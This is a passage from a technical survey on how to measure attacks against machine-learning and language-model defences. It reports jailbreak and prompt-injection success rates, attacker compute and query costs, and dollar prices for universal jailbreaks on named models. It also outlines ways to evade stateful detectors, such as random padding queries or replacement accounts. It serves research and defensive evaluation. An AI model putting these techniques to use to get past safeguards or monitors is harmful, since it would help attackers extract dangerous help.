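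Passing the check is weak evidence, since both tests may be poor. The check also applies only where one attacker knows everything the other knows, so it can't compare the customer who has 1,000 queries with the former engineer who has the training data. Budgets have to match too, because when a test measures computation, the white-box attack can need more of it even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Do white-box failures carry over to weaker attackers?

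A defence that fails against an attacker who has the model's weights might still stop one who doesn't. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on nine image defences, four of which had already done badly in other researchers' white-box tests. Its "pure" black-box attacker trains a surrogate model on the original training data, without querying the target. Its "adaptive" attacker also sends the training images to the defended classifier and trains the surrogate on the classifier's outputs. This adaptation is limited, because the attacker uses the same procedure against every defence. The paper repeated the adaptive attack with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data, using six standard methods to make adversarial examples from each surrogate.

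They scored each defence by its gain, which is its accuracy under attack minus that of an undefended classifier under the same attack. Against the adaptive attacker with all the data, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10. Seven also gained less than 25 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, though not the same seven. Only Buffer Zones gained more than 25 points on both. It runs several classifiers on differently transformed copies of an image and rejects the image unless they all agree. Its strongest version gained 66.7 points against one attack on CIFAR-10, but lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images.

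Of the four defences with known white-box weaknesses, three did no better than the undefended classifier on CIFAR-10 in nearly every test. The fourth, The Odds are Odd, looks for statistical traces of tampering. Averaged across attackers with different amounts of data, it gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. White-box failure therefore usually, but not always, predicted failure at a lower tier. A separate row for black-box results would have shown this exception.

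Gains are a poor measure for that row, however. If an attack leaves an undefended classifier with 99% accuracy, no defence can gain more than one point, so defences look less useful against weaker attackers. One version of Buffer Zones gained only 10.3 points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with 1% of the data, partly because that attacker did less damage to the undefended classifier. Reporting the attack's success rates on the defended and undefended classifiers side by side avoids this problem. Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on queries alone, since a little randomness in the target often defeats them, so their results do not cover everything a querying attacker might try.

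In a later study, *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers with newer defences, including leading ones from RobustBench. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a classifier that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020. Djilani and colleagues concluded that defences built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resist black-box ones, which agrees with the usual argument for testing the white-box case first.

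The 2.17% figure is much less certain than it looks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum had noted in their *SoK* that designers hadn't evaluated any of the transfer attacks it studied on defended models, so a poor result may reflect an attack built for easier targets. Djilani and colleagues themselves raised success rates by an average of 6.49 points when they used robust models as surrogates. The success rate of one attack that combines surrogates with queries rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust targets.

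### A defence built for one tier

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) took the complaint about unrealistic attackers further than most by designing *PubDef*, a defence against only one type of attacker. This attacker downloads public models, runs a known attack on them and submits the result to the target, but cannot train a model or make a long series of queries. Secret weights, rate limits and monitoring are supposed to stop other attackers.

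The defence, PubDef, is a classifier trained on adversarial examples prepared in advance from a few public models. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how those models had been trained mattered most, so they chose one model from each of four groups for CIFAR-10, and three models for the larger datasets. They then tested PubDef against 264 transfer attacks, made by running 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models. They had used only three or four of these attacks in training.

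Their CIFAR-10 results form a small tiered report. The figures are accuracies. The querying attacker runs the Square attack and sees the target's scores.

| Attacker | No defence | PubDef | Best white-box adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 96.1% | 85.3% |
| Transfer from public models | 0.0% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| 100 queries | 36.6% | 55.2% | 77.9% |
| 1,000 queries | 0.2% | 8.8% | 67.3% |

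Against the attacker it was designed for, PubDef is almost 20 points more accurate than adversarial training, with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%, so a white-box test alone would miss this advantage. Adversarial training does better once an attacker can send 100 queries, so someone choosing between the two would first want to know how well the rate limit works.

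Adding random noise to each input, a separate defence against query attacks, can make up for much of this weakness. When Sitawarin and colleagues did this, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries and adversarial training kept 78.9%. PubDef's ordinary accuracy fell to 88.9%, still about four points higher than adversarial training's. An evaluator filling this row should also let the attacker average repeated answers to cancel out the noise, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random resizing.

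Even within its own tier, the 88.6% is PubDef's accuracy against only the most effective single combination of public model and attack method. If an attacker can submit several versions of an image, the relevant figure is accuracy against all of them together, which could be lower. The 88.6% also depends on which public models exist. When Sitawarin and colleagues left either of two particular groups of public models out of training, accuracy fell by 28.5 or 31.7 points, depending on the group. PubDef may be vulnerable if someone publishes a model trained in a new way, so this row needs a date.

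Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that a well-financed attacker could probably get around PubDef by training a private surrogate, perhaps using the target's own answers as labels. This is the adaptive attacker that Mahmood and colleagues described. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of PubDef since, so how much such an attack would weaken it is unknown.

The same tests do, however, provide a second result for adversarially trained classifiers. For ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues compared PubDef with a classifier from the same 2020 work by Salman and colleagues. That classifier's accuracy fell from 63.0% to 36.2% under the worst transfer attack, so it lost over 40% of the images it had classified correctly. Djilani and colleagues had reported 2.17% success for LGV against a classifier of this kind. The two studies may have used different sizes of network, but the choice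 of attacks probably explains much of the gap. LGV is one attack, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues took the worst of 264, half of them from robustly trained surrogates. Both results describe an attacker who cannot query the target, and a report that gave only the 2.17% would badly mislead readers about that attacker.

Evidence from speech recognition suggests that such a defence may lose most of its advantage when the attacker learns how it works. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a defence for companies that take a public speech model and train it further on private data. It measures the damage by word error rate, so a lower figure is better for the defender. Against attacks developed on the original public model, the average error rate was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for a standard defence designed for white-box attacks. When the attackers knew the procedure, which is now published, and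 built their surrogates accordingly, the figures were 43.1% and 45.0%, so the lead shrank from 15 points to about two. Giving the attackers the private training data as well added roughly another 4.5 points to the error rate.

### Twelve defences for language models

Sitawarin was also a lead author on *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically used fixed lists of known attack prompts, or general-purpose attacks run with little computing power. The new tests used automated methods that propose a prompt, then revise it based on the system's response. The figures below are the shares of test cases in which these attacks succeeded.

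| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Checks text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
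| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

For comparison, fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

The results also depended on the underlying model. The detector figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, and in 75% with no defence. The researchers thought that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. They left out defences that make an AI agent fix its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have failed in most of the chosen cases. Such defences suit only some tasks, but because they were excluded, the failure of all twelve tested defences cannot be used to estimate how often defences fail in general.

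In one experiment, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase, so the higher score was not evidence about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. An evaluator who relies on an automatic grader should at least check a sample of its results by hand.

Human red-teamers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

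The 100% pools the successes of all participants, though. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search also ran only once on each scenario, while hundreds of people may have tried each one independently. If a tier represents one skilled person, 75% is the more relevant figure, although it comes from the best of three people who did not spend equal effort on every scenario. The 100% is more relevant to a system that many people will attack and where one success is enough, for example because whoever succeeds can post the prompt online.

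MELON and Spotlighting were both broken, but a table that reported only this would omit how differently they affected the success rate per attempt. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of human submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. An attacker would therefore need nearly 30 times as many attempts, although this is a rough estimate because of the mix of skills and the contest's scoring rules. Spotlighting gave no such protection on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the success rate was 43.7% with the defence and 28.8% without it.

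### Weak attackers and weak tests

Most of the new attacks did not need the weights. They worked by sending text to the system and using its responses, so they belong to black-box tiers. The original evaluations went wrong mostly by testing those tiers badly, which is not a reason to stop reporting on weaker attackers.

Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, a fixed attack succeeded in 23% of cases. The automated search reached 76% without information about the defence, and 95% when given the published paper and code. Of the 72-point increase, 53 points came from letting a black-box attacker revise the prompt and 19 from telling the attacker about the defence. A tiered report could include all three figures, but it would be a mistake to list the 23% as the black-box result, because a black-box attacker who could revise the prompt reached 76%.

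The fixed attack is still some guide to how a defence performs against people who copy prompts from a forum and try each one once. *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts that detectors can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But this tier is narrow. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries it needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defence and the model. Someone who starts revising copied prompts with an automated tool could therefore leave the lowest tier in an afternoon.

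Even an attacker who sends one prepared prompt can be dangerous if a model closely related to the target is public. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested a smaller version of MetaSecAlign using attack text developed on other models. Text from a related model with a similar defence succeeded 63.9% of the time. With the target's own weights and five further rounds of optimisation, the success rate was 78.3%. Text developed on models from two unrelated families never succeeded. An evaluator who tried only those two families would have reported 0% for an attacker whose real success rate was at least 63.9%, so a row based on transfer attacks should name the models used to develop them.

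## Measuring attacker effort in queries and computation

Two defences can fail equally often and still require very different amounts of work from an attacker. Cryptographers call the computation, money or time needed to break a system its work factor. Trying every possible 128-bit key would eventually find the right one, but it could take 2¹²⁸ trials, which is impractical. Machine learning has no comparable calculation. Evaluators instead run the attacks they have and record what each one used, though many don't record the resources at all. The *SoK* on jailbreak attacks compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 judged attacks by success rate alone.

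### Cost per success

The simplest measure divides the attacker's average effort by the ASR:

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ ASR

Suppose an attacker spends an average of 5 queries on each harmful request and gets an answer to 10% of them. Over 100 requests, that is 500 queries for 10 answers, or 50 queries per success. Against an undefended model, the attacker averages 2 queries per request and succeeds 80% of the time, or 2.5 queries per success. The defence therefore increases the number of queries per success by a factor of 20.

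Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) call this multiple the Defense Robustness Index in *TRACE*. Their defence, also named TRACE, trains a language model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it replies. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 120 harmful requests and seven attacks that spread each request over several turns. The last column of the table is the index divided by the fall in ASR, which leaves the change in average effort per request.

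| Attack | Unit of effort | ASR, undefended | ASR, TRACE | Index | Change in effort per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Turns | 90.8% | 20.8% | 6.4 | × 1.5 |
| Crescendo | Turns | 74.2% | 14.2% | 5.2 | × 1.0 |
| ActorAttack | Attempts | 45.0% | 4.2% | 11.9 | × 1.1 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Search iterations | 98.3% | 21.7% | 11.5 | × 2.5 |
| ICON | Reformulations | 86.7% | 1.7% | 121.9 | × 2.3 |
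| FITD | Attempts | 80.8% | 20.0% | 6.5 | × 1.6 |
| AMA | Search iterations | 48.3% | 19.2% | 3.1 | × 1.2 |

Each index mostly reflects the fall in ASR, and Crescendo's effort per request did not change at all. The limits on the attacks partly explain this. ActorAttack gets at most three attempts at each request, so its average effort could not have more than tripled, however strong the defence.

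The index of 121.9 for ICON is also sensitive to a single success more or less, because 1.7% of 120 requests is only two successes. With three successes the index would have been about 81, and with one it would have been about 244. With none, the formula divides by zero. A report that uses this measure should give the number of successes beside it.

Five of the seven attacks supplied conversations for TRACE's training. The other two, FITD and AMA, are therefore fairer tests, and AMA has the lowest index of all seven. Miah and colleagues ran the attacks as released, without adapting them to TRACE, so the indices do not cover attackers who know the defence. They acknowledged that someone who knew which signs of manipulation the model detects could write prompts that avoid them.

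Measuring effort per success also assumes that the attacker doesn't mind which request succeeds. In the invented example, the 10% could mean that every request has a one in ten chance of working each time the attacker uses 5 queries on it, or that one request in ten always works and the rest never do. An attacker who wants one particular answer would need about 50 queries in the first case and would probably never get it in the second.

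### Counting computation

Turns, attempts and reformulations are different units, so the index can compare two defences against one attack but cannot show which attack is cheapest. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put different attacks on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Running text through a language model once, a forward pass, takes about

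C ≈ 2NL

A forward pass through a language model takes about 2NL floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 250 tokens, that is 4 trillion FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

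They applied this to three attacks:

- **JailBroken** puts the request into a ready-made template chosen at random, such as a role-play. Each step costs one response from the target and one call to a judge, a language model that decides whether the response is harmful.
- **PAIR** has another language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, which adds the cost of running that model.
- **GCG** is a white-box attack. It appends 20 tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose replacements for them. Each step tries 128 candidates, so it costs about as much as 131 forward passes through the prompt, plus the response and the judge.

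An evaluator then repeats the count with different limits on the number of steps. Each limit gives one point on a risk-compute curve, with the average computation per request on the horizontal axis and the share of requests on which the attack succeeds on the vertical axis. An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests add little to the average.

Ehghaghi and colleagues take two summary figures from the curve. The first, compute to 50% risk, is the average computation per request at the first point where at least half the requests have been broken. This average includes the requests that were not broken, so the computation per success at that point is at most twice as large. The second, average efficiency, is meant to measure the attacker's success per unit of computation over the whole curve. Their formula divides the area under the curve by the largest average computation. This gives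 the curve's average height, which has no unit. The published values are per TFLOP, so they must have been divided by computation again.

They give three reasons for using FLOPs. Running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and software, while the number of operations stays the same. Gradient steps, calls to a helper model and queries to the target can all be added into one FLOP total. A defender can also convert FLOPs into energy, machine hours or money with a suitable factor. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) had already used total FLOPs as an attacker's budget.

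The third reason works only if the conversion factor is about the same for every attack. The jailbreak *SoK* recorded both tokens and seconds for 13 attacks on one model. PAIR used about 74,000 tokens and took 112 seconds, while DrAttack used about 14,000 tokens and took 283 seconds. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the unit, although this example uses tokens and seconds rather than FLOPs.

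### Results for ten models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). They ran each combination with ten random seeds and allowed at most ten steps. The table gives HarmBench results for six of the models. Each cell shows the ASR within ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
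|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 base | 100%; 59.3 | 100%; 11.2 | 100%; 9.2 |
| Tulu3 SFT | 31%; not reached | 42%; not reached | 50%; 52.4 |
| Tulu3 DPO | 52%; 521.2 | 75%; 79.9 | 67%; 40.9 |
| Tulu3 RLVR | 54%; 503.6 | 79%; 72.4 | 90%; 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36%; not reached | 98%; 31.3 | 86%; 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67%; 189.0 | 75%; 44.8 | 83%; 24.5 |

The four Tulu3 models are successive stages in training one 8-billion-parameter model. The base model has only learned to predict text. Its developers then trained it on example conversations (SFT), then on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR). The model resisted all three attacks best after SFT and lost some of that resistance in the later stages. Success rates alone show most of this, but measuring computation helps show the size of the loss. JailBroken needed half as much computation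 to succeed on half of the requests after RLVR as it did after SFT.

Average efficiency is most useful when an attack never reaches 50% success. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% on Tulu3 SFT, but PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's.

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. This training made PAIR less successful and slightly raised the effort JailBroken required, but GCG's success rate nearly doubled. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the safety training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while GCG produces strange strings of tokens. Results also varied by type of request. With JailBroken, the compute to 50% risk on SafeRL was about five times higher for harassment than for cybercrime, so the overall average would mislead someone worried mainly about cybercrime.

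The results for model size partly reflect how computation was counted. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for JailBroken. A model with 14 times the parameters takes 14 times as much computation to run, so GCG would have needed much more computation even without extra steps. JailBroken used 8.2 TFLOPs in total on the smallest model, of which generating a 320-token response took only 0.3 TFLOPs per step. Most of the rest went to the judge, which stayed the same size when the target model grew. An attacker who reads the responses would not need a judge. The ASRs are better evidence of the effect of model size. GCG's fell from 99% to 73%, and JailBroken's fell from 99% to 94%.

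The totals also need checking before anyone converts them into money. Ehghaghi and colleagues put the judge's average input at about 2,000 tokens. By their formula, one call to their 8-billion-parameter judge would use 32 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals they report for whole attacks.

The rankings were nearly the same on JailbreakBench, although the two benchmarks share some requests. All the attacks required little effort by the standards of cryptography. A GCG run over 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request.

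### Why the white-box attack did worse

On Tulu3 RLVR, GCG, which needs the model's weights, succeeded on 54% of requests, while JailBroken, which uses templates and doesn't need the weights, succeeded on 90%. Copying these figures into a tiered report would show attackers with the weights doing much worse than attackers without them, which fails the consistency check between tiers. Attackers with the weights can use the templates too, so the white-box row should include them, which would put it at 90% or more.

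Ten steps is a very short run for GCG. It starts from twenty exclamation marks and replaces one token per step, so ten steps can replace at most half of them. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran it for longer on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the Tulu3 models and from the family they were built on. With one response per prompt, GCG succeeded on 22% of requests after 5 steps and 37% after 250. With 50 responses per prompt, the figures were 46% and 79%.

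The choice of attack also matters. In Boreiko and colleagues' longer runs on ten models, GCG averaged 28% and PAIR 13%, whereas PAIR did better on Tulu3 RLVR. The models, judge and instructions differed, so run length may not fully explain the reversal. The best attack in that study, a random search that does not need the weights, averaged 89%, so GCG is a poor proxy for what a white-box attacker could do. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing, which neither study tested.

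Some of the black-box successes may not be real, because the judge in *Risk Under Pressure* saw the latest prompt instead of the original request. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR's first prompt was about how to download from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt was about how to set up a program to download open-source software, and the judge counted the answer as a success. The jailbreak *SoK* recommends comparing the response with the original request, which would avoid this mistake.

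### Measured cost as an upper bound

If an attack succeeds on half the requests using 500 TFLOPs per request, the most efficient possible attack needs at most 500 to do the same, and perhaps far less. The confidence intervals in *Risk Under Pressure* do not account for the chance that someone will find a better attack. For example, the margin of 1.4 on JailBroken's 25.7 TFLOPs for Tulu3 RLVR describes only variation between random seeds.

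Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Most attacks that optimise a prompt sample only one response at the end, even though one step of GCG takes as much computation as generating 92 more responses of 256 tokens. Beyer and colleagues changed existing attacks to use less computation on improving the prompt and more on sampling responses to it. They reached the same success rates on unchanged models with up to 100 times less computation.

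Sampling more responses per prompt also changed which model looked safer. With one response per prompt, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 37% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% against Gemma and 79% against Llama. On a hosted model, 50 responses require 50 queries, so an attack that saves computation may exceed a query limit. A report should therefore give both the number of queries and the amount of computation.

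Researchers disagree about whether forcing attackers to use more computation counts as protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that it could help a defender as much as making attacks fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues warn of "obfuscated security", in which a model seems robust only because testing it takes so much computation. To filter out prompts that don't resemble ordinary text, they scored each prompt with a simple table of word-pair frequencies instead of the language model itself. They chose the table partly because attackers would otherwise have had to run the model on every trial, which would have made it harder for researchers to test the defence properly.

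Both positions are reasonable, but a defender who relies on the effort an attack requires needs grounds for thinking that attackers can't avoid that effort. The designers of the random-resizing defence turned out to have no such grounds.

### Detection, accounts and skill

A FLOP count treats all queries of the same length alike, but a query that triggers an alarm can cost the attacker an account. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) therefore prices the two kinds separately:

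cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

Suppose a query counts as 1 unit of effort and a flag adds another 100. An attack with 2,000 queries and 50 flags then takes 7,000 units, while one with 500 queries and 200 flags takes 20,500, almost three times as much. The paper recommends reporting both counts so that readers can apply their own weights. It also presents redesigned versions of existing attacks that reduce the flags to a few hundred, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred are plenty to alert a defender.

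Detection can make an attack more expensive without making it harder to compute. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a defence that stores each user's last 10,000 images and checks for suspiciously similar ones. An attacker can avoid detection by sending 10,000 random images whenever an alarm is about to go off. The best attack would have triggered 97 alarms, so avoiding them would take about 970,000 queries and raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500. Nearly all the extra queries are random images, which take no skill or optimisation to produce.

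That estimate assumes the attacker has a single account. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that an attacker with enough resources can continue from another account after a ban. An attacker willing to lose an account at every alarm would need about 97 replacements and no padding. The work factor then depends mostly on the price of accounts, which neither a query count nor a FLOP count includes.

Both counts also leave out skill. A person may need hours to write a good jailbreak, but sending it takes one forward pass. A FLOP count would not include the thinking done by the human red-teamers in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

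### Paying once for an attack

A related problem is that much of the difference between JailBroken's 25.7 TFLOPs and GCG's 503.6 comes from JailBroken reusing existing attacks while GCG has to find new ones. JailBroken starts with templates that other people had already invented, and its total includes only the computation needed to use them. GCG starts from exclamation marks on every request, and its total includes the full search each time.

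If finding an attack takes effort F and each use takes effort U, the average effort per use over n uses is F/n + U. Suppose someone spends 10,000 queries finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each use then takes 2 queries. The first use takes 10,002 queries in total, but the average over 1,000 uses is 12. Anyone who copies the method from a forum needs only 2 queries per use.

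An attack that takes a lot of computation to find may also work on other models. Of the 13 attacks in the jailbreak *SoK*, LLM-Adaptive used the most tokens, about 444,000. Its prompts also transferred best, succeeding on average 43% of the time against models other than the one it had attacked. Ehghaghi and colleagues had less success when they optimised prompts with GCG entirely on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and then tried them on the much larger Qwen3-8B. The prompts worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further steps on the small model soon stopped helping.

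A tiered report should give the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to use it. Once someone publishes the attack, attackers in the lowest tier need only the effort to use it.

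## Measuring attacker effort in money and expert time

Counts of queries and FLOPs don't measure the price of each attempt or the attacker's skill. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safety of AI systems, estimated what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak for a hosted language model (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published how many hours its experts needed. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

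### What FAR.AI tested

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as an invented technical manual with a gap for the model to fill. The other 44 are additions, such as a persona, a false claim of authority, a text encoding or a scripted follow-up message. Each variant combines a core strategy with a set of additions, and more than 100 million variants are possible.

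The test used 1,500 static variants. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The test represents a black-box attacker who recombines known tricks and tries them on the target to see which ones work. This attacker is weaker than the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which revised its prompts.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them ask for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and half state a harmful aim openly. Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three stages, applied separately to each model and domain:

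1. Try the variant on 8 requests, and continue if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and continue if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it a universal jailbreak if at least 54 (75%) succeed.

A variant that works on all 36 technical requests must therefore also work on half of the openly harmful ones. The table counts the variants that met the 75% bar in at least one domain.

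| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to work on Grok and 26 times as likely to work on Gemini. Random search still found the same weak spots, as the success rates of the random and expert variants had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains.

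Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Ten of the expert's variants were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. However, random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

Timm and colleagues got some harmful answers without using a jailbreak. When they asked each question ten times, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none. No model answered any of the openly harmful requests.

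For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, this was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, 5.7% would mean about 18 attempts per success and 1.4% about 71. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because Gray Swan counts one harmful answer as a success, while FAR.AI counts a method that works on most of a domain.

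FAR.AI also turned its test into a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered variant reliably gets practical help in the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it. According to Timm and colleagues, a model that fails lacks safeguards other developers already use, but a model that passes is not necessarily secure. A developer could learn to block these 67 components and still do badly against an attacker who revises prompts.

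### Errors in the automatic grading

Three automatic graders scored each response for compliance, relevance, and how many of an expected list of harmful details it contained. A response had to pass all three. To check the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. The graders agreed with 89% of the final labels. They wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, with the miss rate ranging from 11.4% in cyber to 33% in biology. The overall error rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a second round of labelling. That round covered only the responses where the graders and the human labels disagreed, so it could only lower the measured error rates.

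The 23.6% is hard to apply to the main test, because the sample for Grok 4.3 and Gemini contained roughly equal numbers of responses that the graders had passed and rejected. It is more useful to know that 58 of the 206 rejected responses for these two models, or 28%, were really jailbreaks. A variant that the graders score at 70%, just under the bar, would have a true success rate of about 76% if 97% of its passes and 28% of its rejections were real jailbreaks, as in the sample. The published counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

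The graders' miss rate for jailbreaks on the best-defended models is unknown. The sample included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, none of which was a real jailbreak. It included no responses from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, either, so the dollar estimate doesn't allow for attackers paying for wrong, useless answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, described a study in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse maths questions cut its accuracy by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models.

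### From a count to a price

The simplest price is FAR.AI's spending on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the $58 figure and says both models broke for under $300.

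Timm and colleagues also calculated a more elaborate estimate for each domain. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, they argued, and the simple average counts near-copies of the same jailbreak as separate finds. Their formula has four factors:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried per success × correction for near-copies

The **price per attempt** depends on how much text the model reads and writes and what the provider charges for it.

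The number of **attempts per variant** depends on how the attacker tests. In the main estimate, the attacker tries each variant on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and otherwise tries it on 95 more, for a total of 103. If a share s of variants passes this screen, the average is 8 + 95s attempts per variant, or 17.5 when 10% pass.

The 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. Suppose the attacker accepts a 5% risk of approving a variant whose true success rate is only 75%, and wants an 80% chance of approving one whose true rate is 85%. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of requests needed is

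[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. To keep the risk at 5%, the attacker would have to insist on about 85 successes out of 103. But the cost formula approves a variant with 78, which is 75% rounded up. A variant with a true rate of exactly 75% would reach 78 nearly half the time. Timm and colleagues also adjust the measured success rates before this step, treating 50% or less as zero and 90% or more as certain, but they report that the exact shape of this adjustment hardly affects the result.

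The number of **variants tried per success** is the pool size divided by the number of variants expected to pass both the screen and the longer test. If 50 out of 1,000 would pass, the attacker tries 20 on average for each success.

The **correction for near-copies** rises with the overlap between successful variants. The overlap between two variants is the number of components they share divided by the number of distinct components in the pair, ignoring any that every variant has. For two equally good variants with an overlap of 0.5, the correction is 1.5. For ten such variants, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

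With an invented price of 5 cents per attempt and a correction of 1.5, the example comes to 0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 1.5, or about $26.

The correction may not belong in an expected cost. An attacker who draws variants at random from a pool will, on average, find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. The similarity matters more after the developer responds, because a single fix may stop all ten near-copies.

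Timm and colleagues' estimates by domain are below. The attacker who doesn't screen runs all 103 requests on every variant.

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without screening | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
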